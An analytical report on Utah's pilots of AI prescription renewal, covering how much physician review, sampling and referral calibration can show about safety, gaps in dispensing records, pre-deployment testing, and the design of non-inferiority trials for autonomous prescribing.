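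The same arithmetic limits what Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops can show. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that obliges the AI to block the request or refer the patient. Testing these separately is sensible because an average agreement rate can hide one very bad mistake. But only patients who should trigger a hard stop test whether the AI will notice it. If five of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the AI stops all five, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is still 45%. (This figure comes from the full formula because the approximation 3/n is too rough for five cases.) The state's FAQ requires a clean record "across hundreds of cases," which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients.

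All these calculations assume that the AI doesn't change. Doctronic's contract, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, provides for regular updates to the clinical guidelines and for training the AI on patient outcomes, but it doesn't restart the count of reviewed cases after an update. Correcting a spelling on a label shouldn't restart the count, but if an update changes which patients the AI approves, the earlier cases were handled by a somewhat different AI.

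### Spreading 250 patients over 190 medicines

Doctronic's current list has 190 medicines, so 250 patients renewing one prescription each would supply an average of about 1.3 cases per medicine. The cases would be spread unevenly, with dozens for common drugs like lisinopril and none for many others. A medicine that accounts for 1 in every 500 requests has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 250. Under the original contract, the AI could then have started renewing that medicine without prior approval, even though no doctor had ever seen it handle a request for that medicine.

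The amended rule fixes part of this. Assuming that the medication groups are the nine classes on the formulary, 250 blood thinner prescriptions would average 50 for each of the five medicines in that class, which includes aspirin. If all 50 renewals of one medicine were harmless, the upper limit on its harm rate would be 6%. The same number of prescriptions in the cardiovascular class would average about 6 for each of its 41 medicines.

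Requiring thousands of cases for every medicine would be unreasonable. Lisinopril, enalapril, benazepril and ramipril belong to one family and call for much the same checks, so good results with one are evidence about the others. But the formulary's classes are based mostly on the part of the body or the type of complaint, which can be a poor guide to what the AI has to check. The class for inflammation and pain includes both cetirizine, a hay fever tablet, and hydroxychloroquine, a lupus drug that can damage the retina and requires regular eye examinations. If the AI handled 250 hay fever renewals, that could move both drugs into the second phase, yet it would provide almost no evidence of whether the AI asks lupus patients about their eyes.

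Utah could group medicines by the checks they need, so that drugs requiring kidney tests, for example, would advance together. It could also set a minimum number of cases for each of the more dangerous medicines. Some would take a long time to reach that minimum, and doctors could keep approving those while the rest of the formulary advanced.

### What a 10% sample misses

Suppose the AI issues 5,000 renewals under sampled review and 1 in 1,000 is wrong, so that there are about five wrong renewals among them. Doctors check a random 10%, or 500. The chance that every one of the 500 is fine is

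0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

The doctors therefore have only about a 39% chance of seeing any error, even if they recognize every error in the cases they check. If they check 5%, the lowest share that Doctronic's contract permits, the chance falls to 22%. In either case, they would most likely report no errors, and a reader could easily mistake that for evidence that the AI prescribes safely.

By the rule of three, doctors need to check about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. If they check only 10% of renewals, the AI would have issued about 30,000 by then, about 30 of them wrong.

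Doctors are much more likely to find an error, without reading more cases, if they concentrate on the risky drugs. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 renewals are for medicines like blood thinners, and that four of the five expected errors are in this group. A random 10% sample would include about 50 of the risky renewals. If the doctors instead read 400 of the risky renewals and 100 of the other 4,500, their chance of seeing at least one error rises from 39% to about 96%.

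Weighting the sample only works if the state is right about where the errors are. If all five errors had been among the supposedly safe medicines, the weighted sample would have had about an 11% chance of finding one, much lower than the simple sample's chance. A mistake in how the AI reads pill bottles, for instance, might affect vitamins and blood thinners equally. So the doctors should always read some randomly chosen low-risk cases, preferably more than 100.

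Estimating the overall error rate from a weighted sample also requires an adjustment. In this example, the doctors would find about three errors in 500 cases, or roughly 0.6%, although the true rate is 0.1%. The estimate has to count each risky case they read as 1.25 renewals and each low-risk case as 45.

The pilots already have some targeted checks. Doctronic's contract requires a quarterly analysis of the cases the AI referred to a doctor. In pilots like Nolla's, physicians must immediately review every reported adverse event and clinical disagreement. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes similar audits after incidents at Legion. These reviews are worthwhile, but they start from a referral or a problem somebody has already noticed, so they won't uncover a wrong renewal that the AI approved with confidence and nobody questioned.

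Doctronic also plans to have a language model screen every patient interaction. Doctors could then review every case it flags and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is necessary because the screening model may overlook the same problems as the prescribing AI.

### Small phases and limited exposure

One defense of the early phases is that they are deliberately small, which lets the state collect the data it needs while exposing few patients to an AI that could turn out to be worse than expected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its FAQ that pilots move out of supervision "on evidence, not on schedule," and the office can end an agreement at any time.

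This is a good argument against demanding 30,000 cases of review before issue. At some point the AI's own decisions have to reach patients, or nobody will learn how much harm they cause. Medicine accepts this with new drugs, which often go on sale after trials in a few thousand people, before some of their rarer side effects are known.

How far the argument goes depends on the size of each step. After n cases without a dangerous approval, the rate of dangerous approvals could still be as high as 3/n. If the next phase has m cases, it could therefore include as many as

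3 × m/n

dangerous renewals on average. Under Doctronic's original contract, the step from 250 patients to the next 1,000 gives a figure of 12. That isn't negligible for blood thinners, but a doctor would check each of the 12 after issue and might reach the patient in time. For Nolla, going from 100 patients to 500 more gives 15, though a mistake with an acne cream will usually do less damage.

The step to sampled review is much larger, because Doctronic's contract puts no cap on the number of patients in the third phase. Suppose the first two phases go perfectly, giving 1,250 clean cases, and the AI then issues 50,000 renewals. The worst-case number of errors is now 120, and at a 10% sampling rate doctors would review only about 12 of them. The true number could well be zero, but the third phase can't be defended, as the second can, on the grounds that exposure is small.

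Utah could limit each new phase to the number of cases already checked. At that limit, m equals n, and the worst case is about three dangerous renewals per phase. Starting from 250, the total would double to 500, then 1,000, and would pass 30,000 at the seventh doubling. Doctors would keep checking every renewal after it was issued until the total passed 30,000, or until the rate they had ruled out was low enough for the medicines involved.

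Reviewing 30,000 cases at three minutes each would take 1,500 hours, less than a year's work for one doctor. Finding enough patients would be harder. Utah's pilots can last at most three years, so one that renewed 500 prescriptions a month would reach only 18,000. If none caused harm, the state could rule out a harm rate above about 1 in 6,000.

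## Testing missing records, difficult cases and referral to a doctor

Reviewing more cases doesn't help when neither the AI nor the doctor has seen a relevant fact. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for May 21 record its chair, Alan Smith, as saying that the AI can only be as good as the information it receives, and that patients sometimes leave out parts of their history, intentionally or not. Before physician review ends, the state therefore needs to know what information the AI can access, and whether it refers a case to a doctor when that information isn't enough.

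### What a dispensing record leaves out

Doctronic's AI works from a photograph of the bottle, the patient's answers and the Surescripts record. In a memorandum of May 6, 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called the Surescripts record "a fill record," in contrast to the full health record that a patient's regular clinic keeps, which it called "a clinical narrative."

| What the prescriber needs to know | Dispensing record | Full health record |
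|---|---|---|
| Drug, dose and dates of supply | Yes | Usually |
| Kidney, liver, potassium and other laboratory results | No | Yes, if the patient had the tests |
| Blood pressure and heart rate | No | Yes, from past visits |
| A new diagnosis or a pregnancy | No, though a new drug may hint at it | Yes, if a clinician recorded it |
| A drug that a doctor has stopped | May still look active | Usually in the visit notes or discharge summary |
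| A bad reaction to a drug | At most a gap in the refills | Yes, if a clinician recorded it |

One of the office's examples is a patient who was diagnosed with bipolar disorder after starting a common type of antidepressant. Antidepressants can trigger mania in such patients, and the patient may not mention the diagnosis. Records can also miss that a drug was stopped. If a hospital tells a woman to stop taking spironolactone because her potassium is too high, nobody writes a new prescription. The old one stays in the database and the old bottle stays in her bathroom, so the AI's two checks agree but are both out of date.

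Doctronic's formulary includes the blood thinner rivaroxaban. Suppose a 76-year-old man who weighs 70 kilograms takes 20 mg a day to prevent strokes caused by an irregular heartbeat. The kidneys remove part of each dose, so doctors choose the dose using an estimate of kidney function called creatinine clearance. For a man, the usual formula is

(140 − age) × weight in kilograms ÷ (72 × creatinine)

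Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work less well. Last winter the patient's level was 1.0 mg per deciliter, which gives a creatinine clearance of 62 milliliters per minute. In August it was 1.6, which gives a clearance of 39. At a clearance of 50 or below, the recommended dose for his condition is 15 mg, so he is now taking too much and is more likely to bleed.

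In September, he asks the AI for a renewal. The photograph and Surescripts both show 20 mg because his doctor hasn't yet acted on the August result. He feels well, since a fall in kidney function of this size often causes no symptoms. Asked about his laboratory tests, he truthfully says that he has had the ones he was due. The AI renews 20 mg for 90 days without having the August result.

Every step follows the rules, and a doctor reading the same conversation might well agree with the renewal. Had the August result been available, the right decision would have been to refer him, because he needs a different dose and the AI is not allowed to change doses. Refusing the renewal without referring him would also be dangerous, since he could have a stroke without the drug.

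### Three options for record access

The office considered three ways to deal with this:

- **Option A** would let the AI renew a prescription only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's health record from another provider, or if the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit to the platform.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend retrieving the record or booking the free appointment. Patients could decline both and still get a renewal, but Doctronic would have to record why.
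- **Option C** would leave the pilot as it was.

The office recommended Option B. Its main objection to Option A was that it would shut out people whose records are hard to retrieve or who have no regular doctor, a group that includes about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate it cited. It also expected to learn something from the reasons patients gave for declining. And it thought the extra safety from Option A would be modest, because the formulary already left out the drugs for which a full record matters most, and because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. (It also argued that many ordinary renewals happen without a full record.)

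The concern about access is reasonable, though the 22% overstates it, because under Option A a patient without a regular doctor could still take the free appointment. The safety argument is much weaker. The office wrote that the formulary excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memorandum gives metformin and statins, which are both on the formulary, as examples of drugs for which laboratory results are relevant. It also proposes requiring current laboratory results before every renewal of three other drugs on the formulary.

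Doctors review every renewal only in the first phase, so citing their review does not help decide what the AI should be able to see once renewals are issued without prior review.

Option B could at least produce the evidence needed to decide when to require records. For each patient who agrees to share a record, Doctronic could have the AI decide twice, once without the record and once with it, and count how often the decision changes. If the record changed 2 of 1,000 decisions about cholesterol drugs and 60 of 1,000 about blood thinners, the state would have a good reason to require records for blood thinners but not for cholesterol drugs. The result might not apply to patients who decline to share a record, because they may have no regular doctor and more undiagnosed illness. A sample of them could have blood tests instead.

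### Safeguards for particular drugs

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had objected to several drugs on the list. After consulting clinical experts, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed these changes:

| Medicine | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Ask about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, newly started painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures, and refer the patient if any answer is yes. Require current laboratory results. Limit the first supply to 30 days, with a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that |
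| Prednisone and methylprednisolone | Never renew short tapering courses autonomously. For long-term prednisone, require a doctor's visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test of kidney function and salts within 30 days of the first renewal, and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

Flecainide treats abnormal heart rhythms but can cause fatal ones in people with certain kinds of heart damage. A patient may not know about the damage, and questions in a chat won't find it, so removing flecainide from the drugs the AI may prescribe makes more sense than adding questions.

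The screening questions would not protect the man on rivaroxaban, because he has no bleeding, has started no new painkiller and has no operation planned. The requirement for current laboratory results would protect him, but only if "current" were defined, and the office didn't define it for blood thinners. If results from the past 12 months counted, Doctronic could rely on last winter's normal creatinine and miss the one from August.

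The office's proposal also leaves out ticagrelor, which is on the formulary and prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel. Chlorthalidone is the only diuretic in the proposal, although the formulary also has furosemide, torsemide, hydrochlorothiazide and spironolactone, all of which can disturb potassium levels or kidney function.

In effect, these safeguards bring back a form of Option A for a handful of drugs. That seems right, since there is little reason to demand a full health record before renewing a hay fever tablet. Flecainide has since come off the list. In later slides for the medical board, Utah also listed improved requirements for health records and continuity of care, and a clearer process for certain drugs. The slides don't show whether a blood thinner renewal now requires a laboratory result.

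### Measuring referral

However much information the AI has, some cases will be beyond its ability, and it must refer those patients to a doctor. It is more useful to treat referral as a safety function and measure how well it works than to describe it as a feature that a system either has or lacks, as companies tend to do.

Suppose an AI receives N requests and would get E of them wrong if it decided them all. It refers R requests, and C of the errors are among those. The share of cases it decides is then

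(N − R) ÷ N

and the error rate among the cases it decides is

(E − C) ÷ (N − R)

Both numbers are necessary, because an AI can reach an error rate of zero by referring everyone. Here is an example with 1,000 requests and 20 errors:

| Cases referred | Errors among them | Cases decided | Errors left | Error rate among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 200 at random | About 4 | 800 | About 16 | 2% |
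| The 200 least certain | 15 | 800 | 5 | 0.6% |
| The 400 least certain | 18 | 600 | 2 | 0.3% |

Referring 200 cases at random makes 200 patients wait without lowering the error rate among the remaining cases. If those 200 cases contain 15 of the errors, the rate falls by more than two thirds. Referring another 200 catches only three more errors, which may be worth the extra waiting for blood thinners but probably isn't for acne cream.

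An AI can attach a confidence to each decision and refer cases below a threshold to a doctor. The AI is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 980 of every 1,000 decisions made with 98% confidence are correct. Whoever sets the threshold needs the AI to be calibrated in order to predict how many decisions will be wrong. If the state tells a company to refer every case below 99%, and decisions that the AI rates at 99% are right only 96% of the time, patients will receive four times as many wrong decisions at that level as the state expected.

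Calibration alone isn't enough, though. An AI that gave 98% confidence to all 1,000 requests in the example would be perfectly calibrated, since 980 of them are right. But its scores would be useless for deciding which requests to refer to a doctor, because they wouldn't distinguish the 20 errors from the rest.

Utah's published figures don't show what Doctronic's AI would have done with the cases it referred, so outsiders can't work out how many errors the referrals prevented. Doctronic could easily fix this by having the AI record a provisional decision before each referral and hiding that decision from the doctor who takes over the case.

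Even a well-calibrated AI can give the man on rivaroxaban the wrong dose. Suppose he is one of 100 patients who look identical to the AI, and only he has had a fall in kidney function that it has no record of. If the AI approves all 100 prescriptions with 99% confidence, it is well calibrated, because 99 of the doses are right. No confidence threshold can refer him to a doctor without also referring the other 99.

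A fixed rule should stop the AI from renewing rivaroxaban without a recent creatinine result, however confident it is. Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists clinical complexity, conflicting information and signs of a complication from the drug as automatic triggers for referral to a doctor, but not a missing test result. The AI does refer some patients because they need laboratory work, as ACDIS reported, but reviewing doctors still wanted laboratory results for some of the renewals it recommended.

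Referred patients also need a doctor's decision in time. If the man has two days of tablets left and a doctor takes a week to respond, the delay will leave him without tablets and at risk of a stroke. The state should track how long referred patients wait and how many never get a decision.

### What prescribers want from referral

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, argue that calibrated referral is a minimum condition for autonomous prescribing. They propose three design requirements:

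- The AI must have calibrated confidence and refer any case that falls below a set threshold.
- When it refers a case, it must tell the doctor why it is uncertain. The evidence may not favor one treatment over another, or the patient may be unlike those in the AI's training data.
- It must provide a traceable record of its reasoning for each decision, so that others can audit the decision and assign responsibility if something goes wrong.

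The second requirement is partly a guard against automation bias. A summary of treatments helps the doctor when several are reasonable. But when the AI has little data on similar patients, its suggestions are poorly supported, and LaRocco and colleagues would hide them. The uncertainty about the man on rivaroxaban has a third cause, a missing creatinine result, so the most useful referral would simply be a request for the doctor to get it.

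The researchers also surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe, three quarters of them physicians. They asked whether the clinicians would support AI agents prescribing without a clinician's sign-off:

| Type of prescription | Support for patients without complex conditions | Support for patients with complex conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
| Renewal of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
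| Initial prescription, low or high risk | 5% or less | 5% or less |

About two thirds of respondents (67.4%) said they would not permit AI to prescribe without a calibrated referral mechanism. Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to be mainly responsible for setting the referral threshold, which is relevant to Doctronic's idea of tuning its own AI to approve more renewals.

When the AI was uncertain because several drugs were reasonable, 71% of the clinicians wanted a summary of the options. When the patient was unlike those in the training data, 46.9% wanted only the clinical data, but 36.9% wanted the summary. The clinicians' preferences varied with the reason for the uncertainty, as the researchers expected, but they were far from unanimous.

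The survey measures opinion, so it can't show whether autonomous prescribing is safe. Clinicians may be wrong about a system they haven't used, and they have a professional interest in the answer. Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues expect that people with negative views were somewhat more likely to respond. With 136 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the 23.5% runs from about 17% to 31%, before accounting for any such bias. The survey also didn't define "low-risk," so respondents may have had different drugs in mind.

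The questions about calibration are the hardest to interpret. The survey described a system that refers cases below a confidence threshold, but didn't explain what "calibrated" meant. Respondents rated the uncalibrated system as less safe than one with no referral mechanism at all, which is odd, because even a poor mechanism would catch some errors. They may have been worried about false reassurance or reacting to the word "uncalibrated." The 67.4% also probably includes people who wouldn't permit AI prescribing under any conditions, since the question didn't offer that answer.

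LaRocco and colleagues discuss a good objection to their proposal. Medicine often relies on treatments that nobody fully understands if the outcomes are good, and a narrow formulary might keep patients safe without any measure of confidence. Utah has mostly relied on such a formulary. This works well for drugs that are safe for almost everyone, but a list of drugs can't distinguish one rivaroxaban patient from another. For drugs like rivaroxaban, the AI needs some way to recognize cases it shouldn't decide, using either calibrated confidence or fixed rules about missing results.

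### Tests to run before deployment

A company can test much of this with written cases and simulated patients before any patient is at risk. The live pilot is a poor substitute because difficult cases are rare and nobody knows the right answer in advance.

**Wrong or incomplete answers.** The testers could write 200 cases in which one hidden fact should change the decision, and have the simulated patient reveal it only when asked directly. For example, a man on a blood thinner might deny taking painkillers because he thinks of his ibuprofen as "something for my knee." The testers would measure how often the AI discovers the fact or refers the case to a doctor. They should also include matching cases without the hidden fact, because otherwise an AI that referred every patient would get a perfect score.

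*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this general kind, built from 996 medical cases. The simulated patients differ in how much they volunteer, how well they understand health information and how distressed they are. The researchers plan to release 579 of the cases, and in 180 of those someone else speaks on the patient's behalf. They tested models from 12 families on the 579 cases, requiring sound clinical decisions, good communication and correct use of the software tools in the same consultation. The best model met all three requirements in only 23.4% of cases.

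These were full consultations, many of them based on journal case reports, so the figure doesn't estimate how often an AI would get a lisinopril renewal wrong. The more relevant finding is that models that asked more questions tended to make better clinical decisions but also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements. Zhu and colleagues point out that the increase in such statements may be partly because these models wrote longer replies. Still, a company that has its AI ask more questions to fill in incomplete histories should also check what the AI tells patients.

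The test cases should include patients with several illnesses who take three or more drugs. Lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide and ibuprofen, for example, are all on Doctronic's formulary, and each is a routine renewal for many patients. Together they can injure the kidneys, especially in an older person who becomes dehydrated. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the system checks for drug interactions at every renewal. The tests should check whether it catches harmful combinations of three or more drugs, because a program that compares drugs two at a time can miss them. They should also include patients for whom the right treatment for one illness makes another worse.

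**Other languages.** The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has received anecdotal praise for the system's multilingual support, which could help patients who struggle to find a doctor who speaks their language. But the system could converse well in Spanish and still make less safe decisions than it does in English. A Spanish speaker who feels "mareado" may be dizzy or nauseated, and the difference matters for someone on blood pressure tablets. Testers can run the same cases in each language and have a bilingual clinician examine every case in which the decision changes.

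Error rates should be broken down by patient group, because an overall rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, an overall error rate of 2%. If 100 of the patients are over 80 and 8 of the errors involve them, the error rate is 8% for that group and 1.3% for everyone else. Referral rates need the same breakdown. An AI could have an excellent safety record with patients over 80 because it referred most of them to a doctor, but it would then be of almost no use to them. Utah plans to measure effects in particular patient groups later in its pilot, but tests on written cases could reveal large differences before the pilot starts.

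Deployment should also wait for independent adversarial testing, which in Doctronic's case identified potential vulnerabilities under deliberate misuse.

Passing all these tests would justify starting a supervised pilot, but not ending physician review. Simulated patients vary only in the ways their writers thought to include, and real patients will present cases the writers didn't anticipate. Much medical AI research stops at this stage. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of AI systems that carry out medical tasks in several steps. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small expert evaluations, and researchers assessed uncertainty and safety less consistently than task performance.

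### Retesting after updates

A company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the clinical guidelines or the referral threshold. It could keep a fixed set of cases, add every error found in the live service, and run the old and new versions on all of them. An outside body should keep some of the cases secret so that the company can't train its AI on the answers.

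The company should compare the old and new versions of the AI case by case, because a lower error total can hide new errors. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 2,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 16 wrong, having fixed 14 of the old errors and introduced 10 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would happen by chance more than half the time, so the improvement may not be real. A clinician should still read each of the 10 new errors. If several involve patients with kidney disease, the update has probably made the AI worse for them, and the company should hold it back even if the total number of errors fell.

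An update can also change how often the AI is wrong at a given level of confidence. A 99% threshold that let through 5 errors in 800 decisions with the old version might let through 15 with the new one. The company would need to recheck calibration and, if necessary, set a new threshold before the updated AI decided any cases without prior approval. For a small change, running the fixed cases might take an afternoon. If an update changed many decisions, doctors should go back to approving the affected kinds of renewal until the new version had its own record.

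## How to design a trial that measures patient outcomes

Tests on written cases can show that an AI makes sensible decisions, but not whether its patients are hospitalized more often than others. To measure that for prescription renewals, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to different renewal methods and follow them for about a year.

### Three ways to renew a prescription

The trial needs three arms, meaning groups of patients who renew in different ways:

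- **AI alone.** The AI approves renewals and sends them to the pharmacy without a clinician's prior approval.
- **AI with review before issue.** The same AI makes the same recommendations, but a doctor has to approve each one.
- **Usual care.** Patients renew however they would have done without the AI.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| AI alone and AI with review | Does removing the doctor harm patients? |
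| AI alone and usual care | Are patients better or worse off with autonomous prescribing than they are now? |
| AI with review and usual care | Does the service help or harm patients while doctors still approve everything? |

Suppose over a year, drugs seriously harm 2% of patients in usual care, 1.5% of those who use the AI with physician review, and 1.9% of those who use the AI alone. If the trial were large enough to trust these differences, the company could truthfully say that its AI was slightly safer than usual care. But removing physician review would have harmed 4 more patients in every 1,000, and a trial without the AI-with-review group would not have shown this. Leaving out the usual-care group would also be risky, because the AI could be equally safe with and without review but less safe than usual care.

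The usual care arm would also settle much of the argument about what to compare the AI with, because it would include careful visits, hurried renewals and patients who run out of tablets, in their real proportions. The AI may help people without a regular doctor much more than it helps those with one, so the researchers should randomize the two groups separately and report results for each.

Patients whom the AI refers to a doctor should stay in the AI's results, because referral is part of how the AI works. Counting only the renewals that the AI approved would leave out its most difficult cases.

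Some doctors may object to letting the AI prescribe alone before anyone knows whether it is safe. One safeguard is an independent committee that sees the results as they come in and can stop the trial. Doctors could also review each case the AI handles alone soon after it issues the prescription, and step in only when a patient is in immediate danger. The researchers would then have to count each intervention as a failure by the AI, or the AI would look safer than it is.

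### Why patients can't choose their own arm

People who choose an AI service differ from people who don't. They may be younger, healthier and more comfortable with phones, or they may have lost their insurance and put off seeing a doctor for years. These differences could skew the results of a cheaper study that compared existing Doctronic users with people who renew prescriptions through a clinic.

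Suppose the AI has no effect on hospital admissions, and each year 1% of patients under 65 and 5% of older patients are admitted. If 20% of the AI's users and 50% of the clinic's patients are 65 or older, the admission rates will be 1.8% for the AI and 3% for the clinic. The AI will seem to have cut admissions by 40%, but only because its users are younger.

Random assignment balances the differences between patients in each arm on average, including the ones nobody has measured. Researchers can adjust for known differences such as age, but they usually don't know how carefully each patient takes tablets or why somebody avoids doctors. They would recruit people willing to accept any of the three arms, and a computer would randomly assign each person to one arm for the whole year, since harm can build up over several renewals.

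Assigning individual patients works well for comparing the AI with and without review, because the software can send each patient down the right path. For the comparison with usual care, it may be better to randomize whole clinics. A nurse who notices that the AI asks about ibuprofen may start asking every patient about it, which would make the arms more alike. The drawback is that patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. The number of patients needed grows by a factor of

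1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ measures how alike patients at the same clinic are, from 0 (no more alike than patients at different clinics) to 1 (identical). With 50 patients per clinic and a ρ of 0.01, the trial needs 49% more patients.

Patients will know whether they dealt with an AI, but the people who judge the outcomes don't have to. When a patient on a blood thinner has a bleed, someone must decide whether the drug caused it, and a doctor who distrusts AI might be quicker to blame the drug if the AI renewed it. To prevent this, two physicians could judge each case from hospital records after a clerk has removed every reference to how the patient got the prescription.

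### Outcomes and follow-up

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Serious drug-related harm | Physicians who don't know the patient's arm judge each death, admission and emergency visit |
| Emergency visits and admissions for any reason | Hospital and insurance records |
| Disease control | Blood pressure, blood sugar or cholesterol at the end of the year |
| Days without medicine | Pharmacy records of when each supply began and ran out |
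| Missed chances to change treatment | Physicians read the full record at the end of the year and look for times when a dose or drug should have changed |

Missed chances to improve treatment matter because the AI may not change a dose. Suppose the woman on lisinopril has a blood pressure of 152 over 94, and the AI renews the same dose four times in a row. No single renewal harms her, and she stays out of the hospital. But a doctor who had measured her blood pressure might have doubled the dose. Years of high blood pressure make a stroke more likely.

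Patients may go fewer days without medicine with the AI than with usual care, because it makes renewing easier. The researchers should report those days separately from harms, so that a large gain in convenience can't hide an increase in bleeding. They should also name one main outcome in advance, preferably serious drug-related harm, because if they measure five, one might favor the AI by chance.

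Patients in usual care see doctors more often, so doctors will find more of their problems, such as early kidney disease. Counting new diagnoses would therefore make the AI look safer than it is. Measuring everyone the same way at the end of the year avoids this. Monthly measurements would be worse, because patients with high readings would go to their doctors, adding a check on the AI that wouldn't exist outside the trial.

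A trial of 90-day renewals may need to follow patients for far longer than 90 days. A potassium supplement can cause harm within weeks, but the extra bleeding risk from slightly too much rivaroxaban accumulates over months. A year covers about four renewals, which is long enough to see whether the AI keeps renewing a treatment that has stopped working. Few evaluations run that long. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of evaluations of AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, in which 83% of the evaluations measured technical correctness and only 5% measured behavior over time.

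### The non-inferiority margin

A non-inferiority trial tests whether the AI alone is worse, by more than an acceptable amount, than the same AI with a doctor checking it. This is more useful than testing whether the AI alone is safer, which few people would expect. The researchers must fix the acceptable amount, called the margin, in advance.

At the end of the trial, the researchers subtract the harm rate with review from the harm rate without it and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies below the margin, the AI alone is non-inferior. This rule comes from drug trials and appears in the US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) and the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). The FDA guidance covers only trials of whether drugs work,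 but the European draft also covers trials of whether one treatment is as safe as another.

The number of patients needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the harm rate expected in both arms and d is the margin. The 1.96 gives an AI whose harm rate is higher by exactly the margin at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and the 0.84 gives an AI that is truly no worse an 80% chance of passing.

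With a harm rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, the trial would need about 3,070 patients per arm. Halving the margin quadruples that to about 12,300. The totals for all three arms are about 9,200 and 36,900, before allowing for dropouts. At 500 new patients a month, the smaller trial would take about a year and a half to enroll and another year to follow up, which fits within Utah's three-year limit on pilots. The larger one would take more than six years to enroll, so it would need patients from other states.

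Suppose the smaller trial finds serious harm in 61 of 3,070 patients with review and 68 of 3,070 without it. The difference is about 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.95. The AI alone passes, but it would have failed with a half-point margin.

When the expected harm rate is 2%, a margin of one percentage point allows harm to rise by half, which could mean up to 1,000 more people seriously harmed each year among 100,000 patients. If the expected rate were only 0.2%, the same margin would allow harm to rise to six times the expected rate. A margin of 0.1 percentage points would be more sensible in that case, but it would require about 31,300 patients per arm.

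A method can meet the margin even when the trial shows that it is worse. With 50,000 patients per arm and harm rates of 2% with physician review and 2.4% with the AI alone, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The whole interval is above zero, so the AI alone is more dangerous, but it is also below a one-point margin. FDA guidance includes a result of this kind among its examples. Under the European draft, meeting the margin doesn't guarantee a favorable decision, because regulators still weigh all the benefits and risks.

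The company shouldn't set the margin, because a wide one makes its AI more likely to pass. The EMA's earlier guideline, which the new draft is meant to replace, requires both a clinical and a statistical justification for the margin. For a renewal trial, the state could appoint an independent panel of patients, doctors, pharmacists and statisticians to set the margin, and publish it with the reasons for it before the first patient enrolls.

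The panel should weigh any extra risk against what patients get in return. The AI is cheaper and more convenient than usual care, and some patients might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk for that. But patients who use the AI with review already have most of those benefits. Removing the review would shorten their wait, and the company would keep much of the saving unless it cut its price. The margin for comparing AI alone with AI plus review should therefore be tighter than the margin for comparing it with usual care, even though this makes the trial larger.

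### How a worse method can pass

Careless work usually makes it harder to prove one treatment better than another, but it can make it easier for a non-inferiority trial to succeed because it tends to make the arms look alike. The European draft calls this a lack of "assay sensitivity," meaning that the trial can't detect differences that exist.

Suppose the AI alone seriously harms 3.2% of patients over a year, compared with 2% for the AI with review. The true difference is 1.2 points, so the AI alone should fail a trial with a one-point margin. Here is how often it would pass with 3,070 patients per arm:

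| What happens in the trial | Observed harm with review | Observed harm with AI alone | Chance that AI alone passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 2% | 3.2% | Under 1% |
| 30% of AI-alone patients have a doctor check their renewals anyway | 2% | 2.84% | 6% |
| The researchers find only half of the harms | 1% | 1.6% | 28% |
| Both of these problems occur | 1% | 1.42% | 55% |
| Follow-up stops after 90 days | 0.5% | 0.8% | 93% |

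The second row is an example of crossover, in which patients get the treatment meant for another arm. Non-adherence, in which patients don't follow their treatment, can also shrink the difference between the arms. For example, if many patients in both arms stop taking their tablets, unsuitable renewals will harm fewer of them.

Researchers normally use intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all patients in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterward. This preserves the balance that randomization created, but it also counts AI-alone patients who saw a doctor as if they hadn't. According to the international statistical guideline ICH E9(R1), quoted in Lynggaard (2024), ignoring such switches when counting patients causes problems in non-inferiority trials similar to those of intention-to-treat analysis.

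Counting only patients who stuck to the plan can also favor the AI. People who feel worse are more likely to go to their own doctor, so excluding everyone who did would remove many of the AI's worst cases. It is better to keep crossover rare, report how much occurred, and analyze the results both ways. Researchers should distrust a pass that depends on the method of analysis.

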